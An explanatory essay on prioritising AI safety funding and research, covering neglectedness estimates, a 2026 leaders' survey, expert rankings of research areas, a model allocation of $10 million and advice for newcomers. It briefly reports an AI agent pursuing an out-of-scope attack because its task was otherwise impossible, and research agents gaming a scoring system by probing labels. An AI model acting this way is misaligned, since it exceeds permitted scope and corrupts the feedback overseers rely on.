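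Paper counts are also a poor stand-in for R, since they measure a field's output rather than its inputs. McAleese counts 122 people in interpretability and 8 in agent foundations, a ratio of about 15. The ranges in the Shallow Review, which groups agent foundations with other theory, allow any ratio from 5 to 67. An estimate of relative neglect based on one of these numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

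There is also no good reason to assume that B and k are the same for both fields. Suppose a funder thinks interpretability has a 50% chance of reaching its goal by the time its resources are 100 times larger, while agent foundations has a 5% chance by the time its resources are 1,000 times larger. Then k is about 0.109 for interpretability and 0.007 for agent foundations. These invented odds give another ratio of 15, which would exactly cancel the difference in headcount. The funder could still prefer agent foundations if they thought its success would be far more valuable, but they would have to argue for that separately.

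Defining a topic more narrowly can make it look more neglected. If a funder divided interpretability into ten equal subtopics, each would have about 66 papers and would look ten times as neglected as the whole. But each would also cover about a tenth of the problem, so the value of an additional researcher would be unchanged. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly chosen problems tend to look better than broad ones, and that importance and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. An estimate for agent foundations can't combine the importance of solving alignment as a whole with the number of people working on agent foundations alone, because people working on other approaches are also trying to solve alignment.

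### Objections and replies

The assumption of diminishing returns is weakest for the smallest fields. A new field needs groundwork, such as finding a first set of good questions and training people who can supervise others. *A cause can be too neglected* recommends considering what a cause could achieve once that groundwork is done. Feng argues more broadly that most real returns follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. One of Feng's examples is solar energy, which was far from neglected in the first half of 2025, when global investment in renewables reached a record $386 billion.

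80,000 Hours expects returns to diminish across broad areas, but accepts that they may increase within an organisation or when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. AI safety as a whole passed that threshold years ago, but agent foundations, with 8 people in McAleese's count, is still below it. Another researcher there might achieve unusually little for lack of colleagues or mentors, or might make the next five hires much more productive. The formula can't distinguish between these cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the field itself.

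*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that even where returns diminish, the less crowded problem isn't always the better one. Two problems can have returns curves of different heights and shapes, so the next dollar may still do more on the higher curve after a billion dollars than on the lower one after a million. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *ITN framework* describes an alternative by Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder. They replace neglectedness with "leverage", a factor for how existing work affects the cost-effectiveness of additional work. Leverage can therefore also describe constant or increasing returns, but it is much harder to look up than a budget.

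*Against neglectedness* raises a related problem about all-or-nothing goals, such as a vaccine or an AI system that must be aligned exactly right. If a fixed amount of work is needed and nothing counts until the end, every hour contributes equally and early work has no advantage. This objection applies when people know how much work is needed. For example, if every major developer must adopt a safety technique, persuading half of them may achieve little. When people don't know how much work is needed, each hour has some chance of being enough, and Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem gives logarithmic returns in expectation.

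People may also have good reasons for staying away from a problem. 80,000 Hours calls neglectedness a good proxy only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons. Its example is ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of global ill health but has few institutes working on it directly, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to solve. A low headcount is therefore some evidence of low tractability, but how strong it is depends on who decided against the problem and what they knew. Markets would underfund protection from extinction even if the work were easy, because future generations can't pay for it. The people who moved the Machine Intelligence Research Institute out of technical research, however, knew agent foundations well, so their decision is stronger evidence. A funder should find out their reasons before treating the shortage of researchers as an opportunity.

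The same goes for future resources. A problem that looks neglected today may be about to receive a great deal of money, as AI safety did in 2025. 80,000 Hours has no general solution, but advises looking at where funding is heading and not giving any area an extremely high neglectedness score. Cotton-Barratt assumes, for simplicity, that other funders won't react to what one donor does. In practice, an early grant can attract more money by showing that a field is worth supporting, or it can fill a gap that a larger funder would have filled a year later. In the second case, the grant lets the work start a year earlier and frees the larger funder's money for something else. The value of that freed money depends on how well the larger funder would use it.

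A total such as $1,852 million also treats all dollars as equally effective, which they surely aren't. *Against neglectedness* cites a list of 76 British animal charities, of which only four appeared to focus on factory farming, the problem its author considers most important in that area. Some efforts cancel each other out, as when climate activists campaign both for and against nuclear power, but a simple count adds the two sides together. If half the new AI safety money in 2026 went to work of no value, effective resources would rise from $566 million to $1,209 million, and a well-chosen dollar would be worth 47% of its earlier value instead of 31%. Only donors who can tell which work is valuable would benefit from this difference. For a donor who chooses as other funders do, the average new dollar would be worth about 23%, because half of the money would achieve nothing.

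80,000 Hours says the best people in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median person, so differences in how well researchers fit a field can easily outweigh a tripling of its resources.

Counts are too low when they leave out indirect effort. Biomedical researchers contribute to the study of ageing without meaning to, and engineers who make AI models more reliable may contribute to alignment. 80,000 Hours counts only direct work towards neglectedness and accounts for indirect work by adjusting tractability, since doubling direct work will achieve less where others have already tried the obvious approaches. Counting indirect work towards neglectedness also works, but whichever method is used must be the same for every problem in the comparison.

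The most common mistake in informal use is double counting. Suppose problem A gets a tenth of the money that problem B gets. An evaluator gives A ten times the credit for neglectedness, then ten times the credit for tractability because cheap opportunities remain. This counts one fact twice and makes A look 100 times better than B instead of 10. Low funding can also raise the importance score if a problem is still large only because nobody has worked on it.

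Defining tractability by a doubling of resources avoids most of this double counting. A field with little money needs little money to double, so 1/R already accounts for how cheap its opportunities are. An evaluator should ask what share of the remaining problem a doubling would solve, and should not count the small number of people working on it as a reason for a high answer. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* argues that a large share of the published critiques target the informal version. That is fair for double counting, but unusual returns curves cause problems for the formal version too.

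Michael Dickens makes a different objection in *Evaluation frameworks*. People usually fund particular projects, not whole causes, and they can often estimate a project's marginal impact directly from its record, adjusting for the strength of the evidence. Dickens would use the three factors to decide which causes to investigate, then set them aside. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic cause prioritization*, similarly describes the criteria as "additional proxies" for expected cost-effectiveness in Open Philanthropy's practice. Dickens's advice is good wherever a record exists. But for research that might prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, a direct estimate requires guesses about the same three factors, and writing them down separately makes them easier to check.

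### Safety compared with capabilities

The formula for the value of another safety researcher, B × k/R, doesn't include the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending. If capabilities spending doubled and nothing else changed, that value would stay the same. Advocates often cite this ratio, however, arguing that safety is neglected because AI companies spend far more on making models more capable.

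Capabilities spending affects marginal value only when it changes one of the terms. It can raise B by making powerful systems arrive before people know how to control them. It can raise or lower k, since better models help with safety research but also create new ways for a system to evade supervision. It can also push up salaries and the price of computing power, so that a safety dollar buys less. An advocate who uses the comparison as an argument has to say which of these effects applies and roughly how large it is.

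The ratio itself is worth looking at because the order of discoveries may matter. Cotton-Barratt's talk compares dynamite, which extracts gold quickly but destroys some of it, with a drill that is just as efficient and does less damage. If the drill comes first, nobody will want the dynamite. Likewise, a safe way to build advanced AI would be worth much more if it arrived before an unsafe one.

Even then, a very unequal ratio doesn't imply a high marginal value. Suppose, as a simple model, that the chance of a good outcome is S/(S + C), where S is the effective effort on safety and C is the effective effort on capabilities. A little more S then raises that chance at a rate of C/(S + C)². For a given S, this rate is highest when C equals S. If C is 100 times S, extra safety work is worth only about a twenty-fifth as much as when they are equal. Real AI development isn't a contest of this form,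 but the example shows why a hundred-to-one spending gap could discourage giving as easily as justify it.

Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, compares 80,000 Hours' estimate that a few thousand people work on the main challenges from AI with the far larger number working on climate change. This helps someone choose between the two causes, but not between interpretability and policy work. Because the estimate covers all the main challenges, it should be paired with the importance of all of them, not just of power-seeking systems. *Everything is neglected* argues that almost any cause gets less than it "should", and recommends comparing a cause with the alternatives that donors are actually considering.

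### Checking a claim that something is neglected

1. Write down exactly which problem, year and unit the claim covers. The importance estimate must cover the same problem.
2. Find out who is missing from the count. If the true number could be twice as large, halve the marginal value and see whether the conclusion survives.
3. Decide whether past spending, this year's spending or the total before a deadline matters most, and include money that is likely to arrive soon.
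4. Ask informed people who chose not to work on the problem why they stayed away.
5. Estimate what share of the remaining problem a doubling of resources would solve, without using low funding as a reason.
6. Calculate the marginal value with η = 0.5 and η = 1, and also with η = 2 if the field can't absorb money quickly. If the ranking changes, the claim depends on the returns curve.
7. For a field with fewer than about 100 people, check whether it needs mentors, tools or a first set of good questions before another person could be productive.
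8. Compare the problem with the best realistic alternative for the same dollar or person, using a direct estimate for any specific project that has a record.

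## Which risks and research areas should get more

Experts disagree about how important and tractable different risks and kinds of work are. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in the field, asked attendees which should get more effort. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. Most wanted more effort on stopping people from seizing power with AI, and few chose technical safety research as among the fields that most needed to grow.

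Respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The median respondent saw an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

In one question, respondents rated whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks "on the current margin", from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

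- AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more or much more.
- "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-term future good as well as survivable, scored +0.51.
- Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14.

If individual answers typically differed from the mean by about one point, the sampling error on each score would be about 0.13. The first result would then be very reliable for this group, while the last would be hard to distinguish from zero. The last result also combines two groups that disagreed, since respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. Perhaps the second group thinks there is enough time to solve alignment, so that the remaining question is who would control the aligned systems.

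Respondents also chose up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and China–US relations led the list. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of respondents. This is weak evidence that they rejected it, because it fell only three or four people short of the 21% that the average sub-field would have received if everyone had used all three choices. Respondents could also consider it the most important field and still think that others needed the extra resources more.

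### Objections to the survey

One critic argued that the organisers invited people partly because they already shared a set of views, gave them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented the poll as agreement among leaders. Several of those memos called for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk. Another commenter complained that the averages mixed major thinkers with less influential ones, and named five groups with different outlooks, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause. An attendee thought that about half of those groups were decently represented.

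The organiser accepted that the meeting selected for people concerned about existential risk, and that some of them answered the survey after reading the agenda and memos. But attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and many people had probably answered before reading them. Disagreements over resources were also part of the reason for running the survey. These points are a reasonable defence against the charge that the memos produced the result, but they don't make the sample representative, and the organiser acknowledged that the critic had identified a real effect.

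The critic also found the word "margin" ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others may have imagined a fixed one, in which more for one risk means less for another. One respondent wrote that all the issues deserved much more support, so they had used their answers to show which seemed most neglected. A score of −0.14 could therefore mean "cut this" to one person and "grow this more slowly than the rest" to another. A repeat survey could avoid this by asking people to divide $100 among the options.

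### More experiments on current models

*Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that researchers should expect to align deep learning systems through empirical work, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often "dumb hacks and intuitions". Current models provide failures to study. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites the case as an example of misalignment.

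This case assumes that lessons from current models will carry over to much more capable ones. Researchers can test this with experiments from one model generation to the next, but they can't test it for a system that could defeat its overseers, because people might not be able to recover from the first failure.

Technical experts also favour practical work. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work. It invited 515 people, mainly researchers who had written important papers in each area, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

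- Importance: solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable advances.

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two averages. The table shows the top four and some others relevant to the arguments here.

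| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 | 3–4 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
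| Finding hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.6 | 16 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | 4 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 8 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 | 4 |

Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm. Several areas of security engineering, such as access control, scored high on importance but low on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest these need larger programmes lasting two to five years.

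The exact order of the ranking means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, it would have fallen to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues say that every area in their top 15 averaged at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but two averaged 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability. The results for finding hidden capabilities and for evaluation methods deserve the most trust because each area had 14 or more ratings.

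Respondents may also have favoured their own subjects. All but one of the 53 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales, as one would expect if people choose to work on what they consider important and feasible. The threshold for severe harm is also far below extinction, so a test that prevents an expensive cyberattack could score as well as one that prevents a takeover.

The leaders' and the technical experts' views are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues left out governance, so their respondents couldn't choose it. A funder could give most new money to policy, as the leaders prefer, and spend the technical share on evaluations and monitoring, as the experts prefer.

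### More theory

Judging research by what $10 million can achieve in two years puts slow, difficult work at a disadvantage. In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the whole field has this bias. He compared the field to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he lost them in the park.

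Wentworth explains the bias with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems and gets some small but tangible results. He carries on, and funders keep paying him because they can see that he produces something, even though nobody can easily measure how much it helps humanity survive. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not they matter. Wentworth thinks companies add to the effect, because a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI will choose whichever theory of safety is easiest to reconcile with racing.

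A third newcomer, Carol, shows how individuals turn away from hard problems. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check it, so that they can't trust any feedback. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns within seconds to something easier. She justifies the switch afterwards, perhaps by saying that the easier problem is a useful step or that future AI systems will solve the harder one.

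The expert ratings fit Alice's story quite well, since eight people rated her problem important but much less tractable than evaluations. But Wentworth's model explains only why researchers would gather around easy problems, and he acknowledges that it doesn't show those problems are unimportant. He assumes that most current work misses the main difficulty, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments.

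One argument for theory comes from Nate Soares of MIRI. He expects that when a system becomes generally capable, its abilities will extend to new situations much better than its alignment will, so safety properties that held before will break. If he is right, success with current models is weak evidence about the systems that matter most. The case for theory also assumes that somebody can make progress on the hard problems now. Wentworth thinks people with roughly the ability and training of a physics postdoc can, and he would recruit them into a community mostly separate from the present field.

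Some replies defended research that Wentworth had dismissed. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference he had praised, called debate research vital and pointed out that alarming demonstrations probably influence policy more than deep science does. Another reply compared interpretability with language models in 2019, when nobody could tell whether OpenAI's GPT-2, a program that wrote amusing stories, was a step towards AGI or a dead end. The comparison is fair, but it applies equally to theory, so it is a better argument for funding several approaches than for favouring any one.

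Mathematical results also limit what theory can guarantee. Großmann cites a 2026 proof that no general procedure can decide whether a system will satisfy an alignment property on every possible input, if the system's design is flexible enough to run any program. For simpler networks, a procedure can decide this but may take impossibly long. These are worst-case results, so guarantees for restricted systems may still be possible, but they count against any plan that depends on a single test to certify every future model.

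### The grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving is funding more rigorous work on alignment through a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organisation that wants either to make people more confident that alignment will work or to find out why it is hard. The base grant is $108 million, including a small budget for grants to other researchers. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

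Resolution's staff argue that this is the right time for theory because AI systems can now make real progress in it. They also say theorists have more ways to check whether an answer is right than researchers who try to raise a score in an experiment. If so, Alice might get further today than she would have in 2024. But Carol needed a starting point, and a system that is very good at proving theorems may not help much with choosing which theorem to prove. Resolution seems aware of this gap. Its grant isn't only for theory, as it is also hiring experimentalists and plans small and medium-sized experiments.

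It does change how neglected theory is. If each researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing power, the base would pay for 36 people for three years. The Shallow Review estimated that 14–73 people in total worked on theory in 2025.

Other theorists compete for small sums. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, had more than 100 applicants in its first round and gave $132,000 to eight of them, according to Manifund. Many of the rejected applications may have been weak, but with so little money involved, a modest donation can still change how much work gets done.

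### More policy, advocacy or a slowdown

Supporters of policy work think better techniques won't be enough if companies have no obligation to use them. The memos at the February summit showed broad agreement that voluntary safety commitments need independent oversight and stronger governance. One respondent wanted to prepare for a serious accident short of catastrophe, because the public response might depend heavily on what advocates had done beforehand. Another would have added a separate category for slowing or pausing AI and marked it "much more". That respondent admitted a pause would be hard to achieve, but thought every plan that involved continuing at full speed looked fragile.

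MIRI goes furthest, calling for a stop to AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved" (quoted in Großmann). Großmann supports political measures but objects to this condition. He doesn't expect alignment ever to be solved once and for all, because human values change and even well-aligned systems can do harm when they interact with one another and with institutions. If he is right, a pause on MIRI's terms would never end, and governments would need another standard for deciding when development could resume.

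All these proposals assume that governments or companies will act in time and that others can verify what they do. A slowdown depends on this more than the other proposals do, because one major developer that carries on could defeat it. Some funders are working on verification. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. Jaan Tallinn lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer, for instance by verifying agreements as neutral parties.

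Advocacy is probably less neglected than it was when the summit's attendees put it at the top of their list. Leading the Future, an American political committee that opposes AI regulation, began with more than $100 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October 2026 it had reported a quarter with no new donations, while committees that favour AI safety had become "a major funding force". But election spending doesn't pay for policy research, such as work on how to inspect a data centre, so that research could still be short of money.

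### More on concentrated human power

An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants could help the owner take over a country. A government or company with enough such systems would need fewer soldiers, officials and workers, whose refusal to cooperate has often limited what rulers could do. This is why many people at the February summit thought risks from aligned AI could matter as much as risks from misalignment. One respondent added that politicians and the public may find this threat easier to understand. Another would leave AI-enabled bioterrorism largely to national security agencies and concentrate on authoritarian rule, because those agencies are more likely to cause it.

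This assumes that alignment will work well enough for people to stay in control of their AI systems. The more someone doubts that, the less it matters who owns the systems. Doubters may still support some of the same projects, since secret development by a single company or state makes takeover easier both for people and for AI.

A separate group of experts also considers concentrated power a serious risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports their views on 24 risks over 2025–2030. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for five risks, including power centralisation, and above 5% for all 24, even if organisations and governments made practical efforts to reduce the danger. According to MIT Sloan, they reached these judgments over several rounds meant to show where they agreed and disagreed.

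Those figures can't refer to catastrophes on the scale the summit's attendees had in mind. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 78% or more. The risks surely overlap, which lowers that number, but it would still be hard to reconcile with a median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100. The study supports taking concentrated power seriously, but it shouldn't be used to compare that risk with extinction.

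SFF seems to be shifting towards this concern. In its 2026 round, it asked how to avoid concentrations of authority and how AI could strengthen freedom (the Freedom track), and how AI could empower people with little power (the Fairness track). The totals are the ones Manifund recorded in October.

| Track | Evaluators | Expected | Recommended | Share of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $10–20 million | $13.49 million | 21% |
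| Freedom | 3 | $2–4 million | $31.22 million | 49% |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4 million | $8.02 million | 13% |
| "Synthetic Mean Recommender" | none listed | none given | $10.40 million | 16% |

The $31 million in the second row may include grants for work other than preventing tyranny, because each track is a panel of evaluators that could assess eligible applications on any subject. SFF also made its estimates before Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. Only adding up the individual grants would show how much went to work on concentrated power.

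### More on present harms

Critics of existential-risk research often say that it takes money, talent and attention away from harms that AI already causes, especially to marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Its supporters see this as "deferred justice", in which people suffering now must wait while others deal with speculative dangers. Some safety researchers reply that ethics research tends to produce broad criticism that engineers can't easily turn into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller present both positions without choosing between them.

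The distraction argument depends on the two causes competing for the same people, money and attention. This is doubtful for researchers, since few collaborate across the divide and someone who leaves interpretability probably won't start studying biased hiring. It is also unclear whether donors who fear extinction would otherwise give to AI ethics. The argument is more convincing for political attention, because a legislature may pass only one major AI law in several years. Even then, a law requiring outside testing of AI systems could serve both causes.

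People can also put present harms first because they consider existential catastrophe very unlikely, or because they give more moral weight to people alive today. Neither position requires the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms, and a better estimate of how neglected each field is won't change either one.

### Splitting $10 million

A donor with $10 million can make these assumptions explicit and see how much each one matters. The numbers below are invented but reflect the disagreements described above. Set A suits someone who expects AGI after 2032 and thinks alignment is going fairly well. Set B suits someone who expects AGI sooner and doubts that current methods will last.

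| Assumption | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of importance: misaligned AI | 40 | 75 |
| Share of importance: concentrated human power | 40 | 20 |
| Share of importance: present harms | 20 | 5 |
| Chance that experiments on current models help | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that theory helps | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that policy or a slowdown helps | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that work on human power helps | 20% | 20% |
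| Chance that work on present harms helps | 50% | 50% |

The first three kinds of work all aim at misaligned AI. Both sets also assume that theory and human power each have a ninth of the resources of each other area. If progress grows with the square root of resources, an extra dollar in either area produces three times as much progress as it would elsewhere, other things being equal.

1. Multiply importance, the chance of helping and the factor for crowding. Theory in set A gets 40 × 0.1 × 3 = 12. This is the value of the first dollar.
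2. Assume that the value of the next dollar falls by half once an area has received $5 million of the new money. O'Brien and colleagues' test of $10 million over two years comes to the same yearly amount. After x million dollars, the next dollar is worth the starting value divided by (1 + x/5).
3. Keep giving to whichever area has the most valuable next dollar until the money runs out.

| Area | First dollar, A | Grant, A | First dollar, B | Grant, B |
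|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on current models | 20 | $3.9m | 15 | $2.0m |
| Theory | 12 | $0.4m | 22.5 | $5.5m |
| Policy or a slowdown | 8 | $0 | 15 | $2.0m |
| Concentrated human power | 24 | $5.7m | 12 | $0.6m |
| Present harms | 10 | $0 | 2.5 | $0 |

The donor can find out which assumption matters most by changing them one at a time and seeing how much money moves to a different area.

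| Single change | Money that moves, starting from A | Money that moves, starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| Use the other set's shares of importance | $5.7m | $7.9m |
| Ignore crowding | $5.9m | $6.0m |
| Use the other set's chance that experiments help | $3.9m | $5.5m |

On average, the answer depends most on how the donor divides importance among the risks and second most on crowding, though crowding matters slightly more when starting from set A. The dispute between experimentalists and theorists affects the allocation less than either, even though it accounts for much of the field's argument. Crowding is the easiest of the three to check. A few days spent counting staff and grants could correct the estimate of crowding, which affects where more than half the budget goes.

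Policy gets little money here, although the summit's attendees put it first, because its assumed chance of helping is only 20% in both sets. Doubling that chance in set B would raise policy's grant from $2.0 million to $6.1 million, making it the largest. A donor who knows a particular campaign or government well might have good grounds for assuming the higher chance.

How widely the money spreads depends on the assumption that the next dollar loses half its value after $5 million. If that happened after only $1 million, all five areas would receive something under set A, from $0.6 million for policy to $3.9 million for human power. If it happened after $20 million, only human power and experiments would get grants. Small sums may still be worth giving separately. The $0.4 million for theory in set A is nearly three times what the Corrigibility Research Fund gave out in its first round.

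## How to tell whether a problem suits a newcomer

A problem that is good for the field to work on can still be a bad choice for a particular newcomer, meaning someone in roughly their first two years of work in the field. Estimates of tractability describe what the whole field could do with more resources. A newcomer needs to ask how likely they are to produce, within six months, a result that someone else can use, given the time, money and help they have.

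The two answers often differ. Engineers at an AI company can make good progress on protecting its models from theft, but an outsider who can't see the company's systems can do very little. Agent foundations may take decades, if it succeeds at all, yet a mathematics graduate might need only a few months to find a counterexample that rules out one proposal. People who confuse the two questions may give up on a hard subject because nobody could solve all of it in six months, or join a promising one that has no part they can do.

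### Six criteria

A newcomer can judge their chances by writing the problem down as one question, adding the result they hope to have in six months, and checking both against six criteria.

Feedback should be fast and reliable. It is fast if someone who tries an idea on Monday knows by Wednesday whether it worked, and reliable if a bad idea usually gets a bad result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let automated research agents submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. The scores came back quickly, but agents learned to work out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. After that, a higher score no longer meant a better method. In mathematics, feedback is reliable but can be slow. Finding a proof may take months, but an expert or a proof-checking program can then tell whether it is right.

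Reliable feedback is especially hard to get in alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it does harm. Researchers rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. A newcomer can therefore get reliable feedback on a narrow question, such as whether a training method makes one model flatter its users less, and still learn little about far more capable systems.

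Compute and model access determine which experiments a person can run. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) mostly trained models with 2–7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes each on a single high-end chip, which an individual can rent. But one of their experiments used an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which outsiders couldn't access. *Notes on My Research Philosophy* describes the ideal project for someone with limited resources as one where cheap, fast experiments greatly reduce uncertainty about a very important question.

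Background knowledge means knowing enough to tell a good result from a bad one. Newcomers can test whether they have it by trying to reproduce a known result from the area, or prove one of its standard lemmas, in a week. Someone who needs two months to get there will have used a third of the six months.

A mentor is someone who has worked on the problem and has agreed to look at results every week or two. Someone who replies only twice a year doesn't count, however eminent they are. Mentors matter most where feedback from the work itself is slow or misleading, because an experienced researcher can often see quickly why an approach will fail.

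A problem suits a newcomer better if a partial result would still be useful should the project stop early. A planned comparison of five models has some value after only two have been tested, while half a proof usually has none. Negative results help others less often than people hope. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues in *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018) that a failed experiment may cover only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an approach, so it is informative mainly when the researcher can explain why it failed.

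Finally, a large laboratory may do the work anyway, and probably will if the result would improve a product and the company can specify the task clearly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. That estimate is about capabilities, but the company's safety teams can use the same AI tools.

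Companies have less reason to repeat their own published experiments, compare themselves with competitors or study failures that would embarrass them. They may also keep what they learn private. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A newcomer's public answer can therefore be useful even if a company already has a private one.

### Scoring two problems

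Suppose a software engineer with some machine-learning experience has six months and is choosing between two problems.

- Empirical: researchers can build a simple lie detector from a model's internal signals. Does the detector still work after someone trains the model further on harmless data?
- Theoretical: would Elliott Thornley's proposed limit on how far ahead an AI system's preferences extend still let people shut the system down if it could build a successor?

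In the table, 2 means no serious obstacle, 1 means an obstacle the engineer could probably overcome within a month, and 0 means one they couldn't. Feedback gets separate scores for speed and honesty. The scores are only illustrative.

| Criterion | Lie detector | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | 2: most runs take an hour or two | 1: small cases take days, proofs take weeks |
| Honesty of feedback | 1: the detector may react to wording, so it needs a second set of lies | 1: others can check the proof, but its assumptions may not fit real systems |
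| Compute and model access | 2: a small open model and one rented chip | 2: almost none needed |
| Background knowledge | 2: the engineer has it | 0: needs much more mathematics and decision theory |
| Mentor | 1: many candidates, but nobody has agreed yet | 0: very few candidates |
| Use of a partial result | 2: one model and one dataset would be informative | 1: a counterexample would help, half a proof wouldn't |
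| Independence from large laboratories | 0: a company could give this to its agents | 2: little commercial reason to do it |
| Total out of 14 | 10 | 7 |

The lie detector has the higher total, but the totals depend as much on the engineer as on the problems. A mathematician whose mentor already works on shutdown would score 2 each for background and mentor on the theoretical problem, raising its total to 11. If the same person needed a month to learn how to train models, the lie detector's total would fall to 9.

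Adding up scores can also hide a fatal weakness. If a company is about to publish the same result, the project isn't worth doing, even with cheap experiments and a good mentor. The engineer should treat any score of zero as a reason to change the question or drop it. In this case, they could test whether companies' published detectors also work on models the companies didn't try, since companies have less reason to run that test themselves.

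Some of the criteria overlap. Small models make experiments both cheap and fast, so empirical projects score twice for the same advantage. The table also leaves out importance, so if every newcomer chose the problem with the highest total, they would crowd into the easiest topics, as critics say much of the field already does. It's better to use the scores to rule problems out, then choose the most important one that remains.

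### What AI research agents change

Any such table goes out of date quickly, because AI agents can now do many of the tasks that newcomers might have started with. METR's time horizon is the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which models fail half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, so if the trend continues, it will grow from 27 to about 86 hours during a six-month project.

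The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more reliable than its length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human completion times were off by as much as they differ between individuals, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

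Agents also do worse on ordinary research work than on test tasks. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's figures showed agents completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

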